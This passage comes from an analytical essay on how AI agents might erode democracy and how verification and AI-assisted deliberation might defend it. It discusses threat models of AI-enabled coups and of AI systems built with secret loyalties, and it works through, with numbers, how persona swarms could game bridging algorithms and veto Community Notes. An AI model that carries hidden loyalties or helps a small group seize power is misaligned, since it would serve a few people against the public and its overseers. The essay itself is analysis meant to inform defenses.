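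### Democracies that eroded while opinion stayed the same

In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), Larry Bartels questions whether European voters turned against democracy. He examined surveys from across Europe between 2002 and 2019, a period that included a financial crisis and the arrival of more than a million refugees in a single year. Average satisfaction with democracy, trust in politicians and attitudes to immigration were much the same in 2019 as in 2002, even though democracy had eroded badly in Hungary and Poland.

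Bartels blames leaders more than voters. Fidesz in Hungary and Law and Justice in Poland campaigned as fairly conventional conservatives against unpopular governments, and began weakening the checks on their power after they won. He thinks populist feeling has existed for decades rather than surging recently, and that politicians draw on it when it suits them. The approval of strong leaders in De Simone and colleagues' surveys may be part of this long-standing feeling, although the share of people who approve has grown in some countries, including Italy.

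His evidence has limits. An average can stay the same while a minority becomes more extreme, and his surveys end before language models could maintain a convincing persona. A severe enough shock can also move a third of an electorate within a few years, as happened in Weimar Germany. But Europe's recent crises had no such effect on opinion, and a flood of AI-written comments would have to disturb people more than a financial crisis to have one.

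If Bartels is right, step 4 of the argument is less likely than claimed, but also less necessary. In 2010 many Hungarians wanted to remove a government that had admitted lying about the economy and then presided over a deep recession, so they voted for the main alternative, as voters in healthy democracies do. AI agents could contribute to a similar defeat by making a government look incapable of running its courts or agencies. Researchers disagree about how often poor government performance leads to democratic backsliding, but voters who only want a more competent government can still elect one that later refuses to give up power.

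## How an elected leader becomes an autocrat, and what AI adds

The future of Hungary's democracy after the 2010 election depended mainly on what the winner, Viktor Orbán, did in office. Step 5 of the argument starts with a leader who has just won an election. He can begin to weaken the courts and the press while voters are still pleased with him, and he may be able to continue after they change their minds.

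### Removing the checks by law

Elected leaders who wanted to end democracy used to do it suddenly. In the 1990s, presidents in five countries, including Peru and Belarus, suspended the constitution and seized power outright. Between 2000 and 2013, this happened only in Niger, according to *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016).

A slower method, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, has become more common. An elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, making it harder for opponents to challenge him. Each change either passes a vote or comes from an elected official, so he can present it as the people's will. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within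 six months.

Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, studies the legal side of this method. An autocratic legalist uses an election victory and the ordinary power to make laws to remove the legal limits on his own rule. Her main example is Hungary, where Orbán's party, Fidesz, turned 53% of the vote into 68% of the seats in 2010. Parliament had a single chamber and could amend the constitution with one two-thirds vote. Fidesz used that power in several ways:

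1. It wrote a new constitution, which only its own side supported, and thousands of pages of new law.
2. It filled the courts, the prosecutor's office, the tax authority, the media regulator and the election commission with loyalists. Capturing the constitutional court took three years.
3. It lowered the retirement age for judges. The oldest judges ran the courts, so nearly half of the lower-court presidencies fell vacant.
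4. It gave its appointees long terms, so that they would stay in office even if Fidesz lost an election.
5. It rewrote the election rules before the next vote, in 2014.

Many of these measures resemble things healthy democracies do. Orbán gave his party control of the constitutional court by adding judges, but he also let citizens bring individual complaints there, so the court could plausibly have needed more judges. Scheppele says few people can follow changes like these, and that citizens who learned about dictatorship from the twentieth century look for tanks and mass arrests instead. Critics of the new autocrats lose their jobs or advertising revenue more often than they go to prison.

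*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021), which draws on sixteen countries, gives another reason why gradual change works. Small abuses divide the opposition, because its members can't agree on which one is serious enough to fight. It also identifies two other causes of backsliding, severe polarization and control of the legislature. Neither requires AI agents, though agents could make polarization worse.

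### Hungary votes Orbán out

Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026, after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 53.2% of the vote to Fidesz's 38.6% (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary election 2026*, 2026). Turnout was a record 79.6%. Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats (bne IntelliNews, *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza*, 2026). That is about 71% of the seats, won with almost the same share of the vote that had given Orbán 68% of them in 2010. *Elections in Hungary* (Gizińska, 2026) attributes Tisza's two-thirds majority to an electoral system that rewards the winning party, whichever party that is.

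Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election gave voters a genuine choice but was not fair. ODIHR's *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026), a statement by international observers, reports "no level playing field" and says that Fidesz benefited from blurring the line between party and state. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) adds that weak rules let third parties collect and deliver postal ballots, and that groups aligned with Fidesz took advantage of this.

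Hungary is therefore a difficult case for step 5. V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's governments, had classed the country as an autocracy for several years, yet voters removed its leader. Tilted rules raise the margin an opposition needs. Tisza's lead of nearly 15 points was enough to overcome them, but a two-point lead might not have been. A leader who stops at Orbán's stage can still lose if enough people turn against him. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, considers corruption a primary reason so many Hungarians turned against Orbán.

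Fidesz's appointees and laws outlasted its defeat, as the party had intended. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) cites a study of 102 attempts since 1900 to reverse a slide into autocracy, nearly 70% of which ended in democracy. But a second study found that over the last 30 years, 90% of the democracies that recovered began another slide within five years. The two findings are compatible because a new slide doesn't always end in autocracy. Together they suggest that a country can recover from step 5 but often has trouble sustaining the recovery.

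Magyar also has the power that Orbán had. By late November his government had removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026). Many Hungarians support reversing what Orbán did, though analysts warn of a backlash, as Hanson (2026) reports in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* Carothers thinks that the government has serious democratic intentions and that the news so far is good. A better test will be whether Magyar gives up some of his own power, the question that Szijarto (2026) raises in *Will Hungary’s Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?*

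### The trend since 2005

According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which presents V-Dem's latest data, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Democracy was improving in 18 countries and declining in 44, up from 12 in 2005. Of the 44 governments responsible for a decline, 32 censored the media and 30 repressed civil society.

The report also says the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in one year, while the measures of elections stayed stable. Executive aggrandizement usually follows this order, weakening the checks that operate between elections before the elections themselves.

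The size of the global decline depends on how one counts. The share of people who live in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, but most of that rise comes from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population and which V-Dem now classes as an autocracy. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy has fallen by only 10% since its peak in 2012. The ratings also rely on experts' judgments. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show little global change. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they say they wanted to start a debate about measurement, not settle how much democracy has changed.

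Most of this decline happened before AI agents existed, so they can't be its main cause.

### Failure to deliver or failure to constrain

Thomas Carothers says in the Democracy Paradox interview *Tom Carothers Says We Misunderstand Democratic Backsliding* that Poland's economy grew faster between 1990 and 2020 than all but one other. Polish democracy still began to erode in 2015. This fits poorly with the popular view that voters abandon democracies that fail to deliver jobs, safety and decent services.

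Carothers and Hartnett (2024), in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, tested that view on twelve countries where democracy had eroded. They looked at the five years before the election that brought the responsible leader to power. Inequality was falling in eight of the countries and roughly stable in the other four, and poverty was falling in nine. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had been through a major economic downturn. Three of the winners, Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Donald Trump in 2016 and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, had specifically promised antidemocratic actions in their campaigns, but the other nine had not. Carothers and Hartnett conclude that the main failure of these democracies was that they did not constrain ambitious leaders, whatever they had delivered to voters.

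They accept that corruption and crime helped some of these leaders win, but add that voters' perceptions of a government matter more than its performance. Duterte, for example, centered his campaign on crime and made a fairly minor drug problem look like a national crisis. If perceptions matter that much, a swarm of AI personas could help a candidate by making a well-run country look badly run.

Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni (2025), in *Delivering for Democracy*, object that a study of only countries that declined can't show whether poor performance raises the risk of decline. Suppose 12 of 100 democracies decline, 3 of them after a downturn. Whether downturns raise the risk depends on the other 88, which such a study leaves out. If 22 of those 88 also had a downturn, the risk of decline would be 12% after a downturn (3 of 25) and 12% without one (9 of 75). If only 4 of them did, the risk would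 be 43% after a downturn (3 of 7) and about 10% without one (9 of 93).

Fukuyama and colleagues combined surveys of about 650,000 people and found that people were more satisfied with democracy in countries whose economies had grown faster. Satisfaction also fell when a country's economy did badly, as in Argentina's 2001 collapse and in Greece and Spain after the financial crisis. They call this evidence purely descriptive, so something else could explain both growth and satisfaction.

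Carothers and Hartnett (2025) reply in *Beyond Performance* that dissatisfaction isn't the same as democratic decline. Between 2020 and 2024, growth per person was 1.9% a year in the United States and at most 0.9% in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. All five countries had high inflation in 2022, but Carothers and Hartnett saw serious democratic trouble only in the United States. They add that people in Greece, Italy, Japan and Spain distrust their governments although democracy there hasn't declined. Their argument is now weaker because Nord and colleagues list both Italy and Britain among the countries in decline.

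The two sides have mostly answered different questions. The twelve cases are good evidence that a democracy can erode while still delivering, and Poland alone would show that. But they can't show how much failing to deliver adds to the risk. The surveys show that bad times make people unhappy with democracy, but not that unhappy people then elect someone who ends it. Beatriz Magaloni, one of Fukuyama's co-authors, says in ECPS's *Democratic Backsliding Is Not Universal* that citizens are still committed to democratic norms and are asking their governments to "please deliver better."

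If Carothers and Hartnett are right, the probability of step 5 depends mostly on how strong the courts, legislature and press are when the leader takes office. The kind of institutional failure in step 3 then matters a great deal, because swarms that attack a court's reputation would help an ambitious leader more than a flood of paperwork would. A court with a two-year backlog of AI-written appeals can still strike down a decree, provided its judges are independent and the government obeys them. But a leader can pack a court much more easily if half the country regards it as corrupt.

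Fukuyama and colleagues argue that slow agencies make citizens dissatisfied with democracy, and they blame the delays partly on procedures that let citizens and interest groups hold up public projects. AI agents would make those procedures easy for anyone to use, so roads and housing could take even longer. A government might respond by abolishing public hearings, and voters tired of waiting might approve. That could be a sensible reform, but it would also help a leader who wanted fewer people to be able to object.

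### Emergency rule in South Korea and Romania

Schroeder and colleagues fear that autocracy could arrive faster if doubts spread by AI swarms lead the public to accept "emergency" rule. Scheppele, by contrast, describes autocrats who avoid declaring emergencies. Two events in December 2024 offer a partial test.

On the night of December 3, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and banned political activity. He accused the opposition, which controlled parliament, of paralyzing the state. Soldiers went to parliament and to the offices of the National Election Commission. Yoon later said he had wanted to check whether the commission's computer systems were vulnerable to hacking. For years, right-wing YouTube channels had claimed that South Korean elections were fraudulent.

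Doubt about the election commission played a part in Yoon's attempt at emergency rule, but it didn't make the attempt acceptable to parliament or most of the public. Crowds gathered outside parliament, and 190 of its 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it. In a Gallup Korea poll the following week, 75% of people supported impeaching him. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and the opposition won the election that followed.

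The doubts had more influence afterwards. Yoon's supporters took up the claims of fraud, some carrying "Stop the Steal" signs, and by mid-January support for impeachment had fallen to 57%. On January 19 a mob broke into a Seoul court that had approved his arrest. Party loyalty probably explains much of the shift in opinion, but the false stories gave his side a reason to defend martial law, which most Koreans had rejected at first.

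The case also suggests that a false story about an election may do damage if the president believes it, even if the public never does, a danger Schroeder and colleagues don't discuss. People still dispute whether Yoon believed the story or used it as an excuse. Human YouTubers had spread it without the help of an AI swarm.

In Romania, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on November 24, 2024. Intelligence documents released ten days later described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him involving about 25,000 accounts. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, in which more than nine million people had voted. The outgoing president stayed in office past the end of his term, until he resigned in February 2025.

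Schroeder and colleagues expect fake accounts to persuade the public to accept an emergency, whereas officials in Romania cited the fake accounts themselves to justify an emergency measure. Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign changed. Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had traced one part of it to a governing party, which denied meaning to help Georgescu. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the court protected voters from a manipulated election or threw out a result that reflected what they wanted.

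Many Romanians didn't accept the decision, and tens of thousands protested in January. Officials barred Georgescu from the new election. In May 2025 Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won it with 54% of the vote against another far-right candidate. The decision therefore delayed a democratic result by about five months but didn't prevent one. A less scrupulous government could claim interference after any defeat, and the claim will sound more plausible as AI swarms become more common. During Hungary's 2026 campaign, the ruling party made what the observers called "unsubstantiated claims of foreign interference", but it left office when it lost.

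People accept emergency rule more readily when it fixes a problem they can see, such as gang crime. CDDRL's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy* reports that many citizens in El Salvador still trust the government to keep them safe after years under a state of emergency. Doubts about an electoral commission give people much less reason to accept emergency rule.

### Censorship by flooding

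A leader in office can do more with AI agents than a candidate can, because he controls the police, the state broadcaster and the public payroll.

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into fear (punishing people for speaking), friction (making information slow or difficult to find) and flooding (burying it under other material). In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), the legal scholar Tim Wu argues that listeners' attention is now scarcer than speech, so a government or its allies can silence a critic by drowning her out. American free speech law, he argues, assumes that governments silence people by punishing them.

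China did this on a huge scale before language models. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the government wrote about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary citizens. The posts rarely argued with critics. Most praised the country or changed the subject, and they came in bursts when protests seemed likely. With AI agents, a government could do the same work with far fewer staff and answer each critic individually.

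Hungary's 2026 election is the best evidence so far on whether flooding can keep an elected government in power. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reports that experts traced at least 90% of the disinformation in the campaign to domestic sources, mainly Fidesz. Campaigners got around restrictions on political advertising by using private Facebook groups and AI-generated videos. Political Capital (2026), a Budapest research institute, found that these videos, some of which showed politicians saying things they had never said, reached large audiences without paid promotion. Public broadcasters also favored the government, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections*.

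Fidesz still lost by nearly 15 points, though it might have lost by more without the videos. *Hungary’s 2026 election*, published by the European disinformation-monitoring network EDMO, predicts that other parties will copy the methods. But Fidesz controlled much of the media, used AI heavily and faced a party that had been obscure less than three years earlier. If flooding could reliably keep an unpopular government in office, it should have worked there.

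Flooding may have failed in Hungary because people could still hear the other side. Tisza, the opposition party, campaigned relentlessly on social media, and independent journalists kept exposing corruption. China combines flooding with the other two methods by blocking foreign websites and arresting some critics. In a country that does neither, flooding can make the truth harder to find but doesn't remove it. The Hungarian campaign also relied mainly on videos, so it is weaker evidence about what agents could do by talking to each voter.

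### Watching everyone and replacing officials

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informants in a country of 16 million. Reading what people wrote took a lot of labor. Suppose each person in a country of 10 million writes 1,000 words of messages a day. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours can read about 115,000 words, so the government would need about 87,000 readers. If a small language model can read a million words for 20 cents, it could read all the messages for $2,000 a day.

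The government must also get access to the messages, which is harder now that many people use encrypted apps. But there is some evidence that AI surveillance works. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases made later protests less likely. Elected leaders who follow Scheppele's pattern might use surveillance more discreetly, for example to find out which civil servants talk to journalists and then deny them promotion.

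Leaders also depend on officials, who may refuse orders. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar warn that a leader could replace such officials with AI agents that obey. In South Korea, a general testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of parliament and that he hadn't done it. The Constitutional Court said parliament had been able to vote quickly partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders halfheartedly.

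Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. If obedient AI systems replace 40 of them, only 10 people can refuse, and the chance that all 10 comply rises to about 35%. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions aren't independent, and one refusal doesn't always stop a plan. But replacing officials with obedient AI systems would remove a check that no constitution mentions and that a new government can't quickly restore.

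An AI system could also check a leader's power if its developer trains it to refuse illegal orders and the leader can't retrain it. A government that controls a model's training could change how every copy behaves at once, far faster than it could retrain a human army.

### Routes that don't go through public debate

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need. They describe three dangers. A head of state could deploy military and government systems loyal only to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government could have sole access to AI capabilities far beyond anyone else's.

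Such a coup could end a democracy within a week, even in a country with healthy public debate, excellent newspapers, trusted courts and no wish for a strong leader. Bermeo found that coups against democracies had become much rarer by the early 2000s, and AI of this kind could reverse that trend. No one has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems. Armies still need people to hold streets and buildings, which limits the danger for now.

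AI could also weaken democracy by making governments less dependent on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states have looked after their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of government revenue. If AI did most of the work, governments could tax its owners instead and would no longer have to fear a general strike.

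Oil states offer a rough parallel, since many governments that live on oil money are autocratic. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that citizens can keep control without much economic leverage if they already have strong institutions. The outcome would then depend partly on how much of the damage in steps 1 to 3 had happened before AI took over the work.

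### Autocrats who believe their own machines

AI may also harm the leaders who rely on it. Autocrats have trouble finding out what people think, because frightened people lie. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make this worse. Democracies have elections, a free press and open argument to reveal an AI system's mistakes. An autocrat who has silenced his critics may train a model on the praise that remains and act on its answers.

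The political scientist Eddie Yang found some support for this in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, a study of censorship in China. The more citizens hid their real opinions, the worse an AI system trained on their writing became at detecting dissent. Data from freer societies reduced the problem. An autocrat could therefore get a more accurate system by training it on foreign speech or by tolerating more criticism at home.

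Bad information could save a democracy by leading the elected leader who is dismantling it into mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where an elected leader destroyed democracy with similar ones where he failed. Where democracy survived, the leader had made serious mistakes, including policy blunders and miscalculations, that cost him his position. If flattering AI systems lead to more such mistakes, some leaders will lose office sooner. But a mistake removes a leader only while voters, judges or his own party can still act on it. Once they can't, he stays in office and the public suffers the consequences of his mistakes.

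## Whether verification and AI-assisted deliberation could block the path

Most proposed defenses apply to the first three steps, because a better comment system won't remove a leader who no longer has to fear voters, judges or his own party. Some would keep fake people out of public debate, and others would help officials and citizens learn from a debate that is already crowded.

### Finding accounts that act together

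A platform can look for AI swarms without judging individual posts. It records what each account does and when, links accounts that repeatedly do the same things at nearly the same time, and looks for groups with many links. Suppose two unconnected accounts have a 1% chance of sharing the same obscure post within an hour of each other in a given week. The chance that they do so five weeks in a row is one in 10 billion. A forum with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs, so even there, a five-week streak between any two unconnected accounts would almost never happen by accident.

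Real people also coordinate online. Union members, for example, get the same email from an organizer and share the same article within minutes. This pattern alone can't distinguish them from a swarm of AI agents, so a platform that removes accounts because of it will silence some genuine campaigns. The platform needs other evidence too, such as signs that many accounts run from the same computers.

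An operator can vary the personas' wording and timing, but their purpose is harder to hide. The personas can create a synthetic consensus only if many of them support the same view in the same place. Spreading that support over more weeks makes them harder to detect but less useful. Detection can therefore help even if it misses some swarms, because it makes those swarms slower and more expensive to run.

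Platforms hold the data and have mixed motives for using it. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, so outside researchers have trouble checking how well the company uses it.

### Proving that a user is a person

Proof of personhood is a way to show that a user is a distinct human without revealing which one. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues describe how it could work:

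1. A resident shows an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. The issuer puts a digital credential on her phone.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without sending the credential itself.
4. The phone also computes a code from her secret key and the forum's name. She always gets the same code on that forum, so she can't open a second account there. She gets an unrelated code on every other site, so nobody can link her accounts.

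In the hospital debate, the property company would need 9,000 people willing to lend it their credentials. If each charged an illustrative $20, the fake crowd would cost $180,000. A small crowd would still be cheap, since at the same price the 85 emails in the San Francisco water heater dispute would have cost $1,700.

A credential also shows only that a person is behind an account, not that she wrote the post. It would limit each resident to one account, which is useful, but it wouldn't help an office whose applicants are all real people using agents to write 40-page appeals.

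South Korea's experience shows the dangers of requiring real names online. From 2007, large websites there had to check users' identities before letting them post. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of one company's sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it had not clearly reduced illegal posts. A personhood credential would avoid much of this danger, since the forum would never learn anyone's name. But a real-name rule is easier to write and enforce, so a government in a hurry may choose it instead.

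Identity checks also keep some people out. A refugee may have no documents that the issuer accepts, and an older resident may have no smartphone. Experts interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest asking commenters only for a ZIP code or their stake in the issue, because people who fear a data leak may not comment at all. That would stop a careless outsider, but not a campaign company that already has a database of names and addresses, including ZIP codes.

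The worst danger comes from whoever issues the credentials. If one ministry issues them all, a leader carrying out step 5 can refuse or cancel his critics' credentials, shutting them out of every forum that requires one. He could also change the software to reveal who posted what. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, which makes such abuse harder but weakens the limit on accounts. With five issuers, one person could hold five credentials, and the company would need to recruit only 1,800 people. A country with independent courts can probably accept a few extra fake accounts in return for that protection. Where the courts are already weak, even several issuers may not be safe, because the government can pressure all of them.

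### Two laws about comments

California's Senate Bill 1159, a law that lets agencies ignore comments from AI systems, passed both houses, 74–0 and 37–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). It should take effect on January 1, 2027.

The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, lets people use AI for their own dealings with government as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted an agency. That clause fits the allegations in the Southern California case well, if AI was involved, but the section contains no penalty of its own.

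Enforcing the law will be difficult. Agencies may use detection tools that meet the standards of an earlier state law, the AI Transparency Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), that act requires large AI developers to provide tools that recognize images, audio and video from their own systems. Such a tool could expose a fake speaker at an online hearing, but it wouldn't help with 20,000 emails, which are text.

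The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026), as introduced, would go further by requiring federal agencies to check each electronic comment as it arrives and verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted it. Agencies would also have to label mass comments (large numbers of identical or substantively identical comments) and publish a policy on computer-generated ones. The bill doesn't ban mass or computer-generated comments.

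The original bill would have let an agency publish one sample of a mass comment along with the number of copies. Committee chairman James Comer offered a substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), that omits this option. Publishing every copy makes the record longer but lets outsiders look for names of people who never signed.

The bill is still a long way from becoming law. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) is a 24–19 committee vote on July 22, 2026 to send an amended version to the full House. The bill's sponsor, Clay Higgins, said he had changed the text to meet the minority's concerns (quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026)), but the vote still split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favor and Democrats against, according to Legis1.

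Checking that a human submitted each comment would catch an agent filing on its own, but it would miss most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, because in those a person submitted what a model had written.

Federal agencies also have less need to count comments than the publicity suggests. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the law on federal rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments as federal officials, think a high total can show roughly where the public stands while hiding the few comments that would improve a rule. Software can help an agency find those comments.

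### Counting groups instead of letters

A bridging algorithm may be more useful to elected councils, which do care how many people hold a view. The algorithm scores a view by its support among groups that usually disagree, so a thousand more supporters from the same group add little or nothing. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for such tools and wants congressional offices to test them, says that 10,000 letters making the same point would count as one view held by one group.

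Suppose the council asks everyone who has written about the hospital to vote on a list of short proposals. Software then groups together those who vote alike. One group is 10,000 people who all sent the same letter in favor of closing the hospital, and the other is 2,000 nearby residents. The simplest bridging score multiplies a proposal's levels of support in the two groups. Polis, an open-source tool for mass discussion, uses a version of this.

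| Proposal | Support among 10,000 letter senders | Support among 2,000 nearby residents | Support among all 12,000 | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the hospital now | 100% | 10% | 85% | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| Close it only after extra ambulances arrive | 60% | 80% | 63% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |

Immediate closure gets more votes, but the ambulance proposal has a much higher bridging score. If another 990,000 copies of the letter arrive, support for immediate closure rises to 99.8% of all voters, but its bridging score stays at 0.10.

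Sending 990,000 letters could not make immediate closure win, but an operator could do it with 800 personas that pose as nearby residents. The personas vote as the real residents do on buses, parking and school hours, so the software puts them in the same group. They differ only on the hospital, where they support immediate closure and reject the ambulance proposal. The group now has 2,800 members, of whom 1,000 support immediate closure and 1,600 support the ambulance proposal. Immediate closure wins because it now scores 0.36 and the ambulance proposal scores 0.34.

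The operator may not need to fake diversity. If it controlled all 10,000 accounts that sent letters, it could have them reject the ambulance proposal, and the proposal's score would fall to zero. A system that rewards agreement between groups gives each group something close to a veto, even a group made up entirely of fake accounts.

X has used bridging for years in Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts. Its basic model predicts each rating of a note as

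average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all of these from past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's helpfulness stays low. A note normally appears only if its helpfulness passes a threshold, so it needs support from people who usually disagree. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found the same veto problem in simulations of the system, where a coordinated 5–20% of raters could keep chosen notes from appearing, even helpful ones.

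RadicalxChange accepts that an attacker could invent a varied set of constituents, and it relies on checking where messages come from to catch them. So bridging can't replace proof of personhood, though it does make each fake account harder to use effectively. Even when everyone is real, bridging can give a low score to a view that is right but has almost no support on one side, as was true of demands for racial equality for generations in the American South. Officials can sensibly use a bridging score to find compromises, but not to decide which minorities deserve a hearing.

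### Letting AI mediate

Google DeepMind ran the best-known experiments on AI-assisted deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of British participants each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the draft that won this simulated election. Members then criticized it, and the first model wrote a new version.

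Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process, while groups that exchanged opinions without a mediator showed no such change. The results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

This is good evidence that AI can help strangers find words they can all accept. But the human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well, not professionals, and 56% is only modestly above half. The system didn't check facts, so a group could unite around a false statement. People may also like a statement because it is vague. The experiments measured agreement and how people judged the statements, but not whether the groups reached better decisions, which a council would also want to know.

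Later work has moved from AI that mediates between people to AI that speaks for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave 746 people three ways to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. They could join a discussion themselves, have an agent interview them and then speak for them, or tell their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

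The results are encouraging for residents who can't attend a meeting, like the night-shift nurse. But people changed their views more when they took part themselves, which supports Lafont's point that deliberation should change citizens' minds. Those who took part talked to four AI agents playing other people, so the study didn't compare agents with a discussion among humans.

In 5,947 further discussions among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions. Agents moved the final budget closer to what their person wanted when they were told to write more or cooperate less, or when they spoke later. Agents running Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running Mistral Large the least. A resident whose agent had a better model or more aggressive instructions would therefore have more say than her neighbor. A council could reduce this by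 giving everyone the same model and word limit, but then the agents would be more likely to share blind spots.

In an earlier test, the agents wrote policy statements instead of dividing a budget. They already agreed, so every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Agents that agree too easily would hide a conflict the council needs to know about.

### What has worked outside the laboratory

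Volunteer programmers in Taiwan set up vTaiwan, a public process for discussing new laws, after students occupied the parliament in 2014. In 2015 it took up Uber, which taxi drivers wanted to ban and many passengers liked. Participants used the online tool Polis to post short statements and vote on other people's. They couldn't argue because Polis didn't let them reply to each other, and they could win wider support only by writing statements the other side would also agree with. Points of broad agreement, including proper insurance, shaped the rules the government later adopted.

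By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and about 80% of them had led to government action. Most of the issues concerned the digital economy, where few people had a party position to defend. The government was free to ignore the results, and participation later declined.

In 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, ran a similar exercise on the city's future. Nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the population, voted on almost 4,000 ideas, with AI helping to sort and summarize them. At least 80% of voters agreed on more than half of the ideas. Better roads and more restaurants are easier to agree on than a hospital closure, but the exercise shows that a small city can consult far more people than could attend a council meeting.

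RadicalxChange concludes that "none of this is experimental". That is a fair description of the software, but it is too strong as a claim about defense because none of these cases tested the tools against an AI swarm trying to capture the result. A council would need evidence from such a test before relying on them.

Enríquez and colleagues make the fullest recent case for these tools. They argue that AI can do three jobs at little cost per additional participant: prompting people to reflect before they post, summarizing thousands of contributions, and moderating. They want to keep AI at a distance from formal decisions, and they don't expect it to make deliberation fast, because people need time to understand each other and change their minds.

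They also acknowledge that language models lean toward Western values, flatter their users and tend to leave minority views out of summaries, and that people may come to rely too much on the models. A model moderating a debate could make it more pleasant by flattering everyone, but leave each side more certain that it is right.

Summaries may be the most serious of these problems, because officials who read only a summary can't notice what is missing. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that every summary determines what an institution comes to know. She wants summaries to be faithful to what people wrote, preserve disagreement, link to the original comments, let people challenge how they were represented, and feed into a decision. The links matter most in the hospital case, where a councillor who reads that "some residents raised transport concerns"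 should be able to open the forty messages from people without cars.

### Choosing citizens at random

Like Pew's surveys, a citizens' assembly keeps swarms out because nobody can volunteer for it. Organizers usually send invitations to random addresses, then choose among those who accept so that the members match the population in age, sex, region and education.

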